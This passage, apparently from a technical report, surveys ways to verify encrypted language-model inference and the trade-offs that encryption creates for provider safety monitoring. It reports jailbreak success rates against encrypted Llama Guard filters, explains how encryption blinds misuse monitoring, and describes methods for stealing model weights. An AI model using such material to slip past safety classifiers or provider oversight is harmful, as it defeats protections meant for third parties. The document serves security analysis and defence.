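If the client could check the server's work before decrypting it, an intruder could not alter the answer undetected, and most of the reaction attacks would fail too. Nobody seems to have published a proof system that covers a whole encrypted language model. Other methods need less computation, but they either miss rare tampering or require the client to trust other servers or a chip maker.

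### The model, the prompt, the circuit and the result

Let $c_x$ be the encrypted prompt, $w$ the model's weights, and $f$ the *circuit*, the exact list of additions, multiplications, rotations and refreshes that the server is supposed to perform. The client wants to know whether the ciphertext $c_y$ it received satisfies

$$c_y=\mathrm{Eval}(f,w,c_x).$$

A server can cheat on any of the four: the weights, the prompt, the circuit or the returned ciphertext.

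Only one $c_y$ is correct, because the evaluation normally uses no fresh randomness. In *HE-OFT* (2026), where several clients jointly fine-tune a model under encryption, the server's result depends only on the ciphertexts, the evaluation keys and public parameters. An honest server therefore always returns the same ciphertext, bit for bit, even under CKKS, whose decrypted values are approximate. If the server samples tokens at random, both sides have to fix the random numbers in advance.

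For every token after the first, the server also uses the encrypted KV cache, which the client never sees. Each check must therefore show that the server started from the cache it had at the end of the previous step. Otherwise the server could continue the patient's conversation from someone else's cache.

A *commitment* ties the server to one set of weights. The server hashes all the weights and publishes the result, a fingerprint of perhaps 32 bytes. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find a second set of weights with the same one. For Llama-3-8B, anyone can download the weights and compute the fingerprint. A provider with a secret model can hash a random string along with the weights, so that outsiders can't use the fingerprint to test guesses about them.

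Viand and colleagues suggest that a client first test a secret model on questions whose answers it knows. If the provider commits to the model's weights before the test and proves with every later answer that it used them, it can't pass the test with a good model and then switch to a worse one. The commitment doesn't show that the model is good at anything the test didn't cover.

### Succinct proofs

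A *succinct proof*, often called a SNARK, is a file that lets the client check that a computation was correct without repeating it. To produce one, the server runs the computation, keeps the intermediate results, and expresses each step as an equation. It then commits to all these values and answers random challenges about them.

Random challenges work well for polynomials, which is convenient because ciphertexts consist of polynomials. Suppose a server claims that

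$$(1+2X)(3+X)=3+8X+2X^2.$$

The middle coefficient should be 7. The client substitutes a random number $r$ for $X$ on both sides and compares the results. The two sides differ by exactly $r$, so the false claim passes only if $r=0$, which has a one in 100,003 chance with the toy scheme's modulus. In general, two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so choosing $r$ from a larger set makes cheating less likely to succeed.

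Rounding is much harder to prove. When a server rescales 3,002,994 by 1,000, the result should be 3,003 with a remainder of −6. But the equation

$$3{,}002{,}994=2{,}003\times 1{,}000+999{,}994$$

is also true. The server must therefore prove that the remainder lies between −500 and 499, and such *range checks* are expensive. CKKS needs them for rescaling and relinearisation, for every coefficient of every polynomial.

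Viand and colleagues measured several proof systems on a small task in the BGV scheme. The server subtracted a private number from an encrypted one, squared the result, reduced the modulus and added flooding noise.

| Method | Server's time | Client's time to check |
|---|---|---|
| FHE without a proof | 0.014 s | No check |
| Groth16 | 634 s | 0.002 s |
| Rinocchio | 443 s | 0.18 s |
| Aurora | 5,028 s | 106 s |
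| Bulletproofs | 8,698 s | 576 s |
| FHE in trusted hardware | 1.26 s | Not given |

Groth16 slowed the server's work by a factor of about 45,000. It also needed almost eleven minutes of setup, which the client and server only have to do once for each circuit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some verifiable schemes are more than 10,000 times slower than the underlying encrypted operations. At that rate, an answer that takes Bel-0 a minute would take a week.

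Bootstrapping was long the main obstacle. According to Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*, a direct proof of one TFHE bootstrapping ran out of memory on a 128 GB machine, even with toy parameters. TFHE bootstrapping is a loop of 600 to 700 similar rounds, so the company's researchers then proved one round at a time. Each proof also showed that the previous one was valid, so the last proof covered the whole loop. Proving the whole loop took about 20 minutes on a typical rented machine.

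*Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) cut the proving time to 7.3 seconds, with a 0.84 MB proof that takes 32 milliseconds to check. In the paper's comparison, a rival system, HasteBoots, took 3.25 seconds, but its proof was 162.5 MB. An encrypted logic operation with the same settings takes 71 milliseconds, so producing Northstar's proof takes about 100 times as long. TFHE also refreshes only one number at a time, while a language model in CKKS refreshes tens of thousands together.

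For CKKS itself, *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) studied three small neural networks with 48 to 192 multiplications between ciphertexts. The smallest has 30 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and 2 outputs, or about 1,500 weights. The range checks took between 84 seconds and just under six minutes on one processor thread. The researchers estimate that their previous method would have needed at least 80 minutes on 48 threads for the largest network.

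They measured the range checks from start to finish but estimated other parts of the proof from timings of their components, and they have not yet timed the client's full check. The part of the proof that describes how the circuit is wired takes up about 170 MB. The networks are shallow enough to run without bootstrapping, so the timings don't include the bootstrapping that a language model needs in every layer.

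Proving one common operation is easier. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) presents a proof only for multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector. The paper's slides report proof sizes of 183 to 250 kB and proving times of seconds. For large matrices, the client does less work than it would by multiplying the unencrypted numbers itself. A language model consists largely of such matrix products, but a server could still cheat in the softmax or the refreshes between them.

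Before the client can check a proof quickly, someone also has to process the circuit into a short summary, which takes about as much work as running the circuit once. *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* suggests spreading this work over many requests that use the same function, as requests to a language model would. Alternatively, the server could prepare the summary and publish its fingerprint. Anyone, including a competitor with good reason to check, could then redo the work and expose a false summary.

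### The largest encrypted computation with a proof

Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025) appear to have produced the largest proof under encryption so far, in *Laminate*. In their October 2026 revision, they ran circuits of $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) additions and multiplications. With proving, the encrypted computation took 21 to 33 times as long, and the proofs were 52 to 54 MB. With a variant that produces larger proofs, it took 10 to 14 times as long.

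In Laminate, the server computes a proof about the hidden numbers while they are still encrypted, and the client decrypts the proof along with the answer. This is fast because the server doesn't prove that it handled the ciphertexts correctly. Relinearisation and rounding don't change the hidden numbers, so the server doesn't need to prove those steps.

Llama-3-8B performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, one addition and one multiplication for each weight. The benchmark is therefore about as large as one step of the model, but it isn't a language model. Laminate works with the exact schemes BGV and BFV, and Cascudo and colleagues argue that proofs of this type can't support CKKS, because they rely on exact arithmetic and CKKS is approximate. The design is also recent, and in May 2026 Peshawaria and colleagues corrected a flaw that would have let a server pass off a false result.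 The correction made the proofs larger.

Proofs about *unencrypted* models are much more advanced. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than Llama-3-8B, whose answers come with succinct proofs, although producing them is still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that requires less computation and tests whether the server's activations are consistent with one another. Both methods need the activations in readable form, so a server that works on ciphertexts can't produce these proofs.

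### Hidden check values

In *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics*, Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid proofs by hiding test values inside the ciphertext. Their library, VERITAS, offers two ways to do this.

In the simpler one, the client fills half the positions of a vector with copies of its message $m$ and the other half with check values whose results it already knows. With four positions, the vector might be $(v_1,m,m,v_2)$. The server applies the function to every position, and the client accepts the answer only if every check value gives the expected result and the copies agree. With eight positions, a server would have to guess which of 70 arrangements the client had used to change all four copies and nothing else, and the chance of guessing correctly becomes negligible as positions are added.

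The other encoding hides the message and a check value in one polynomial, at $Y=0$ and at a secret point $Y=\alpha$. If the message is 3, the check value is 11 and $\alpha=4$, the client encrypts the coefficients of $3+2Y$. Suppose the server should square the message. It returns

$$(3+2Y)^2=9+12Y+4Y^2.$$

At $Y=4$ this gives 121, the square of 11, so the client accepts the value at $Y=0$, which is 9. The polynomial grows with every multiplication, so the client has to help shorten it during long computations.

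Chatel and colleagues reported that making a disease prediction from genetic data verifiable less than tripled the computation and at most doubled the traffic. This is far less overhead than any succinct proof adds. But *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) showed that a server using fully homomorphic encryption can always forge results under both encodings.

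In this attack, the server forges results without learning where the check values are. It compares the positions under encryption and computes an encrypted vector that is 1 wherever a value repeats, so $(v_1,m,m,v_2)$ gives $(0,1,1,0)$. It then uses this vector to combine honest results for the check values with forged ones for the message. Giving the positions different secret keys blocks the comparison, but a variant of the attack still succeeds with probability at least about one in 90 when there are 64 positions.

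The polynomial encoding falls to a fact about remainders. VERITAS computes modulo a prime $t$, and for any nonzero $\alpha$, $\alpha^{t-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1. If $F$ is the honest result and $G$ the forgery, the server returns

$$H(Y)=G(Y)+\big(F(Y)-G(Y)\big)\,Y^{t-1}.$$

The last factor is 1 at $Y=\alpha$, so the client sees the honest check value, and 0 at $Y=0$, so the client sees the forgery. Cheon and Jang note that limiting the depth of the server's computation may prevent such attacks, but a language-model server needs bootstrapping, which removes that limit.

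### Test requests

A client can also mix its real requests with test requests whose answers it knows. If the server alters a fraction $p$ of requests and can't tell which ones are tests, then at least one of $k$ tests reveals the tampering with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Requests altered | Caught with 10 tests | Caught with 100 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 5 |
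| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

A client running tests would soon catch a provider that saves money by using a smaller model for half its requests, but would need many more tests to catch one that alters one request in a hundred. At Bel-0's speed, 299 tests with 100-token answers would occupy the server for about five hours.

Catching a single altered answer is harder still. Suppose the patient sends 1,000 requests, of which 100 are tests. A server that alters one answer at random hits a test only 10% of the time. But an attacker would rarely choose at random. The server can use an encrypted flag, computed as described earlier, to alter the answer only when the prompt mentions ibuprofen. Tests about tax law or French verbs would then all come back correct, however many the patient sent, so $p$ in the formula is zero for these tests.

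Cheon and Jang's attack on another scheme shows that a program can distinguish encrypted tests while computing on them. In that scheme, by Albrecht and colleagues, the server evaluates a keyed scrambling function. The client sends 11 copies of each of 105 real inputs, shuffled together with 10 tests. The attacking server alters the results only for a chosen set of input values, one in every 32. All copies of an input change in the same way, so they still agree. The server escapes detection if none of the 10 tests falls in the set, which has a probability of $(31/32)^{10}$, or 73%. The attack succeeds if at least one of the 105 real inputs also falls in the set, which is 96% likely. Together, these give the 70.2% chance of success that Cheon and Jang report. The scheme's designers had aimed for about one in $2^{80}$.

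When testing a language model, the client should compare scores within a tolerance, not words, because encrypted runs sometimes choose different tokens from the original model even without tampering. The client also needs a steady supply of new questions with known answers. If it reuses a question under the same key, the server can compare the new ciphertext with stored ones under encryption and give correct answers to repeats.

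### Repetition on independent servers

The client can send the same ciphertext to two servers and discard both results if they differ. Honest servers return identical ciphertexts, so the client can compare the results without decrypting them. With three servers, it can accept the result that two of them agree on. Walter mentions a design by Smart that establishes integrity by this kind of consensus.

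Unlike sending test requests, comparing the ciphertexts returned by two or more servers catches a single altered answer, even if the alteration depends on the prompt's topic, unless the attacker controls enough of the servers. Using two servers doubles the computation, which is a modest increase compared with the computation a proof requires. Each server also needs a copy of the evaluation keys and the same software, since a different order of operations would give a different ciphertext. The provider has to share its weights with whoever runs the second server, which is easy for an open-weight model like Llama but unlikely for a secret model.

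The servers have to be independent in practice. An intruder who compromises one machine may well compromise another in the same data centre with the same administrators and automatic updates. If the servers collude, they still can't decrypt the prompt, because none of them has the secret key. But they can agree on a false result and learn from the client's reactions, as a single malicious server would.

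An occasional audit takes less computation. The server signs every result, and an auditor later picks some requests at random and recomputes them. If the auditor checks 10% of requests, it has a 10% chance of catching any single altered answer. That chance is the same whatever the answer is about, because the server signed it before knowing whether the auditor would choose it. *HE-OFT* describes a checker that recomputes results this way and notes that the checker must hold the relevant ciphertexts. By the time an audit finds a false answer, the patient may already have followed the advice.

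### FHE inside attested hardware

Many processors include a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it is running. In the design by Drean and colleagues, the server returns the encrypted result with an attested transcript, and the client checks the transcript before decrypting the result. For a language model, the transcript should contain fingerprints of the program, the weights, the encrypted prompt and the encrypted answer. The client also has to know the correct program's fingerprint, so someone has to publish and review the code.

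In tests by Viand and colleagues, FHE took 1.26 seconds inside Intel's SGX and 0.014 seconds unprotected, a slowdown of about 90 times. It was still hundreds of times faster than the succinct proofs. They sped up some multiplications by running them outside the protected area and checking the results inside it with a random polynomial test like the one above. The tests used small circuits on ordinary processors, whereas an encrypted language model runs on graphics processors with tens of gigabytes of keys, so its slowdown could be quite different.

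A client that already trusts the hardware could skip FHE and send the prompt to the TEE over an encrypted connection. The program inside would decrypt the prompt and run the model normally. Andreoletti and colleagues consider this the practical option for large-scale private inference today, and FHE the long-term goal. The two designs differ mainly in what happens when someone breaks the hardware.

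| Attacker | Trusted hardware alone | FHE in attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator or intruder outside the TEE | Can't read prompts or alter answers | Can't read prompts or alter answers |
| Attacker who can read the TEE's memory | Reads prompts and answers | Gets only ciphertexts |
| Attacker who can forge attestations | Can have clients send prompts to a fake TEE and read them | Can alter answers and attempt reaction attacks |

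Researchers have recently published physical attacks on this hardware. BadRAM (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025) uses *memory aliasing*, where two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks unprotected. TEE.Fail (Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a device on the connection between a processor and its DDR5 memory. Yeoh and colleagues cite both among the problems that compromise the secrecy and integrity of TEEs.

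A technician in the provider's data centre can attach a device to a memory module, which a remote attacker can't do. In 2023, Viand and colleagues argued that attackers had broken the secrecy of TEEs many times but their attestation much less often, which made attestation well suited to use with FHE. The newer attacks weaken that argument. Even so, FHE protects the prompt from an attacker who only reads memory, and an attacker who forges attestations still has to extract the prompt by observing the client's reactions.

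### Security notions that join secrecy and integrity

IND-CCA1, a stronger security notion than IND-CPA, lets the attacker have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted before it receives the one it must identify. Manulis and Nguyen showed that FHE with a proof of correct computation doesn't meet this standard, contrary to a claim by Viand and colleagues. As Walter explains, the server can still run the right circuit on the wrong input. For example, it could run the agreed model on an encryption of $s^2$ taken from the evaluation keys and attach a valid proof.

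In *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, Manulis and Nguyen (2024) ask whether IND-CPA is enough in practice and answer "No!", then "It depends". Their notion of *vCCA*, described in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024), requires that every computed ciphertext be linked to the original ciphertexts it came from. Constructions that achieve vCCA also check that those originals were properly formed, so the proofs require more computation.

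Walter observes that a client can keep the ciphertexts it made and knows which function it requested, so it can check the server's proof against its own records. He calls the resulting guarantee *semi-active security*, or IND-SA. It is defined by a game in which the attacker can submit any ciphertext for decryption but must declare the function and inputs that supposedly produced it. The challenger, who runs the game, refuses to decrypt if the declared result would reveal which messages the challenger encrypted. Walter proves that ordinary FHE plus a sound proof meets this standard.

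IND-SA is stronger than funcCPA, the property that Akavia and colleagues defined for protocols in which the client decrypts and re-encrypts. It therefore suits a chatbot whose client picks each token, provided the client checks a proof for every token before decrypting the scores. But Walter's result covers exact schemes with secret-key encryption, and he leaves CKKS to future work. vCCA would be more useful for a hospital gateway that decrypts answers to questions encrypted by staff laptops, since the gateway didn't make those ciphertexts and one of the laptops might be compromised.

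### What accepting or rejecting a result reveals

A proof that the server ran the agreed computation on the client's own ciphertext stops attacks in which the server adds a hidden test to an answer. These include retries that reveal a prompt, the search for the coefficients of the secret key, answers that end at a position that reveals information, and image links that contain the question. All of them require a ciphertext that the agreed computation would not have produced, and the client would discard it without decrypting it.

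If a proof is about ciphertexts and anyone can verify it, the client can announce that it rejected a result. The server learns nothing new, because it could have run the same check itself. But if the client has to decrypt something to check the result, a rejection can reveal part of the prompt. For example, the server could compute an encrypted bit that is 1 if the patient has kidney disease, multiply it by 1,000 and add the product to one of the hidden check values. The client would then reject the result if the patient has kidney disease and accept it otherwise.

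Chatel and colleagues therefore assume that the server never learns the outcome, because their client hides it by sending dummy requests on a fixed schedule. Cascudo and colleagues list the same weakness for proofs computed under encryption, the type Laminate uses. So the client must still hide its reactions when using the fastest way to prove a large encrypted computation.

A valid proof doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. If a number leaves the range where its polynomial is accurate, an honest server produces nonsense and can still prove that it followed the circuit. The patient may then retry, which reveals to the server that the prompt was unusual. A malicious provider could cause this deliberately by committing to weights that push numbers out of range for certain prompts. Viand and colleagues therefore also require proof that private weights lie within agreed limits.

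Even with limits on the weights, a provider could train a model to give very long answers to anyone who mentions kidney disease. The provider could commit to that model, run it honestly and prove every step, and the number of tokens would still reveal who had mentioned the disease. A client can reduce this risk by accepting only the fingerprint of a published model such as Llama-3-8B, which the provider didn't train and outsiders can examine.

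## What encrypted prompts change for the model provider

FHE hides the client's prompt from the provider, but it doesn't hide the provider's model from anyone. The provider also can't check prompts and answers for misuse as it usually would, because it can't read them.

### Stealing the weights from the server

The server usually multiplies encrypted prompts by unencrypted weights, which *FHEON* (2025), a framework for running neural networks under FHE, describes as typical for hosted models. A thief who copies the server's memory can therefore read the weights but not the prompts. The server encodes the weights as polynomials before using them, but anyone can reverse the encoding. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up 16 GB, which would take about two minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Losing a copy of Llama does no harm because it is public, but a provider with a secret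 model has to guard its machines as carefully as it would without FHE.

The server could also compute with encrypted weights, an option that *FHEON* mentions but doesn't pursue. This suits a hospital that trains its own model and rents servers to run it, because the hospital can encrypt both the model and the prompts under its own key. It suits a commercial provider less well. If the provider encrypted its weights under the client's key, a client who obtained the ciphertexts could decrypt the model. Separate keys would avoid that, but both parties would then have to help decrypt every answer. Memory is another obstacle, because at nearly 300 bytes per encrypted number, as in the KV cache described earlier, 8 billion weights would take up about 2.3 TB.

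### What the client sees of the model

Every Themis client needs the embedding table, which contains 525 million of the model's 8 billion weights. In *HE-LRM*, Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues (2025) object to earlier FHE systems that give clients the table, because it is a product of training and belongs to the model's owner. Their system runs recommendation models. The server does the lookup, and the client only needs to know how many rows each table has.

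Hybrid systems reveal more about the weights. In SAFHIRE, for example, the server computes each layer's matrix product under encryption, and the client decrypts the result, applies the nonlinear function and encrypts it again. To protect the weights, the server shuffles the results into a secret order. With the small matrix from the section on weight products, whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), a client that submits (1, 0) gets back the first column, 1 and 3, in an unknown order, so it learns both weights but not which row each belongs to.

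Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, recovered the contents of every column in all 21 layers of a small image classifier this way, with 5,712 queries and no errors. They could then tell 20 separately trained copies of the network apart and trace 15 fine-tuned versions to the right originals. Noise strong enough to prevent this identification cut the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 59%. Systems that run every layer on the server, such as Themis and Cachemir, avoid this leak because the client never decrypts the intermediate results.

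### Circuit privacy

A client that decrypts only the final result can still learn about the server's computation from the ciphertext. Suppose the client in the toy example sends (12,345, 15,091), its encryption of 1.5, and the server returns an encryption of 3 after computing either $2x$ or $4x-3$. The result decrypts to 3.006 in the first case and 3.012 in the second, because the server multiplied the error of 3 along with the message. The client chose that error, so in the second case it can work out that the server multiplied by 4. The first half of the ciphertext also reveals the factor, because it is now 49,380, four times the number the client sent.

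An FHE scheme has *circuit privacy* if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the server's function except the result. For exact schemes, the usual definition requires that a simulator, given only the public key and the result, can produce a ciphertext that nobody can tell from the server's. CKKS can't meet this definition because its results are approximate. *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak and Santato, 2025) therefore defines circuit privacy with a game. The attacker chooses inputs and two functions that give the same result on them, such as $2x$ and $4x-3$ at $x = 1.5$, and has to tell from the returned ciphertext which function the server ran. The attacker also knows the secret key and the random numbers used to encrypt the inputs.

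Developers of exact schemes can obtain circuit privacy by noise flooding, by bootstrapping repeatedly, or by adding fresh randomness during the computation. For CKKS, Kluczniak and Santato have the server add a new encryption of zero, which hides the pattern in the first half of the ciphertext, and then flood the error with noise. At 128-bit security, networks with a depth of one to three need between 85 and 128 bits of noise, or about 26 to 38 decimal digits, compared with about five digits for flooding a single shared result in the earlier example. The server has to compute with much larger numbers so that the answer stays readable despite the noise. Kluczniak and Santato prove that appreciably less noise would let an attacker win the game.

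*Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) reported that two common libraries, Microsoft's SEAL and Lattigo, did not provide this protection, called circuit privacy. It also noted that the proofs for flooding assume a client that generates its keys honestly and sends fresh ciphertexts. Theoretical designs for dishonest clients exist. According to the paper, however, practical attacks through noise are limited because the noise can't hold much of the server's data. A language model has 8 billion weights or more, so the noise is probably a poor way to steal one, though it might reveal which of two models the server ran.

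Cachemir is also meant to keep the weights secret from the client, a claim Yu and colleagues base on the security of CKKS. But CKKS protects ciphertexts from people who lack the secret key, and the client has it. Their argument therefore supports the secrecy of the prompt but not of the weights, which would also require circuit privacy. Fan and colleagues don't claim that Themis hides the weights from the client, and the model they run, Llama-3-8B, is public anyway.

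### What output scores have revealed

Circuit privacy doesn't hide the result itself, and a model's scores contain information about its last layer. Llama-3-8B computes its 128,256 scores from a vector of only 4,096 numbers:

$$z=Wh,$$

where $h$ is that vector and $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix. If $h$ had a single number, every list of scores would be a multiple of the same list. With 4,096 numbers, every list is a combination of the same 4,096 lists. A client that collects more than 4,096 of them can therefore calculate the model's width. It can also recover $W$, except for an unknown 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplied into it.

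Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could reconstruct the full lists. Extracting the last layer cost $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers didn't extract those two models' last layers, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

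OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. An encrypted service that lets the client pick each token would undo that protection, because it sends the client all the scores. Carlini and colleagues included access to all the scores only as a simple starting point, since they knew of no production service that offered it. For a model as wide as Llama-3-8B, eleven answers of 400 tokens each would contain enough lists of scores for the attack, although errors in CKKS might mean more are needed. The provider can avoid exposing the scores by choosing the tokens under encryption, as Kanpak and Unat's system does.

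The attack recovers one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. A competitor can also train an imitation of a model on its answers, without seeing scores. A provider that can't read requests would find it harder to recognise either kind of copying, but it can still limit the number of requests.

### The dispute over reading prompts

Providers run programs that scan prompts and answers for misuse, and employees review what the programs flag. Under FHE, neither the programs nor the employees can read the prompts or answers. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a security vulnerability because a user could obtain harmful answers without the server detecting it.

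In 2026, providers and their business customers argued about how much access such monitoring requires on unencrypted services. From 9 June, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers with agreements under which it had stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage and extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records every access.

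Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected that the retention policy made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. A customer who trusts the reviewers can still object, because an intruder might copy 30 days of prompts without going through the system that keeps the log.

In August, OpenAI promised to continue storing no data for eligible business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect risks across several interactions. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). As an exception to zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff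 can review them and make the reports that US law requires, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The announcement gave no technical details, so outsiders couldn't check how the system would work.

Anthropic changed course two weeks later with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, manage the encryption keys themselves and have the review fully automated, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack points out.

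Both companies' systems have to examine how customers use the models, and FHE would prevent even automated checks of the plain text on the server. Advocates of confidentiality can argue that access rules protect prompts only as long as everyone obeys them, while encryption also protects prompts from dishonest employees and thieves. Safety teams can reply that FHE protects a hacker's prompts as well as a patient's, and that the hacker's victims never agreed to this.

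A provider that offers encrypted inference has four main ways to limit misuse:

| Measure | Who could defeat it | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier under encryption, verdict visible only to the client | Users whose requests the classifier misses | Nothing directly |
| Check on the client's device | Anyone who controls the client software | Nothing, unless the software reports to it |
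| Verdict released by a separate key holder | Users whose requests the classifier misses, or a dishonest key holder | Verdicts or totals |
| Limits on accounts or models | Approved customers who abuse their access, or thieves who steal an account | Who the customer is and how often they ask |

### A classifier that runs under encryption

Min and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, on the same encrypted prompt as Llama-3-8B. The server computes an encrypted number $g$, which is close to 1 if the prompt is safe and close to 0 if it isn't. For each token of the answer it then returns

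$$Z=gY+(1-g)R+(1-g)\,\xi,$$

where $Y$ represents the model's token, $R$ the matching token of a fixed refusal, and $\xi$ random noise. The client decrypts either the answer or the refusal, and the server doesn't learn which. The noise is needed because $g$ is never exactly 0, so a refusal would otherwise contain a faint trace of the blocked answer.

The encrypted filters made the same decisions as their unencrypted versions 99.7% of the time, but the filters themselves were weak. The tests used 2,215 *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or conversations designed to get past a model's safety training. Averaged over six types of jailbreak, the model gave harmful answers 11.0% of the time without a filter and 7.1% of the time with Llama Guard. With two other filters, which examine the model's activations or gradients, the rates were 11.0% and 10.8%. Llama Guard let through 98.5% of the attacks spread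 over several messages, and it refused 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts.

The check added no waiting time because it finished before the 200-token answer did. Running Llama Guard separately took about 140 GB of extra memory on a second graphics processor. When the two models shared ciphertexts, they needed no extra memory, but the server could handle only 8 requests at once instead of 16.

The provider can't suspend an account for repeated refusals, because the server can't distinguish an account with a hundred refusals from one with none. Its staff also can't read a conversation to find out what went wrong, which Min and colleagues note is possible on unencrypted services.

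A dishonest provider could also train the classifier to refuse every question about kidney disease and then watch for retries and complaints. Clients are safer if the classifier, like the model, is published so that outsiders can test it.

### Device checks and separate key holders

Software on the client's device can check the prompt before encrypting it and the answer after decrypting it. This takes far less computation than a check under encryption. But the user controls the device, and the provider can't tell whether a ciphertext comes from software that ran the check. If the software reports its findings to the provider, whoever decides what it looks for can use it to spy on users.

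Device checks work better in an organisation that keeps its key on a gateway. A hospital's gateway already decrypts the answers, so the hospital can log them and investigate incidents itself. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes a similar arrangement in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where the customer's own staff carry out human review. The hospital could catch an employee who misuses the model, but the provider would have no protection against a dishonest organisation or an intruder who controls the gateway.

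Alternatively, the server can compute an encrypted verdict that the client and an independent organisation decrypt together for the provider. Each would hold a share of the secret key, as in threshold decryption, and the server would withhold the answer until they had decrypted the verdict. They would also need proof of how the server computed the verdict, because a malicious server could send them part of the encrypted prompt to decrypt instead.

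Releasing every verdict would produce many false alarms. In one collection of ordinary prompts, Llama Guard refused 11 of 805. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about three in four honest accounts would trigger at least one alarm in 100 requests. The server could instead add up the encrypted verdicts, and the key holders could reveal only whether an account's total exceeds a limit. This would give the provider a narrow signal about a pattern of use, similar to the one OpenAI intends to receive. The provider's staff still could not review the conversations unless the key holders decrypted them too. If the key holders are able to do that, an attacker who compromises them could also read the conversations.

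### Limits on accounts and models

A provider can decide whom to serve without reading prompts. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards, was generally available. A provider could similarly restrict encrypted inference to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and limit the number of requests per account. But vetting conflicts with anonymity. A patient using a medical chatbot couldn't hide that fact from the provider, even if their prompts were encrypted.

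At present, monitoring encrypted requests would prevent little misuse, because anyone can download a model as large as any in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey and run it without a filter. Encrypted access to a model like Mythos would be far riskier, since Anthropic restricts that model even when it can read the prompts. For such models, serving only vetted organisations that monitor their own gateways seems most workable. Investigators could then still read a suspicious conversation without the provider ever holding a decryption key.
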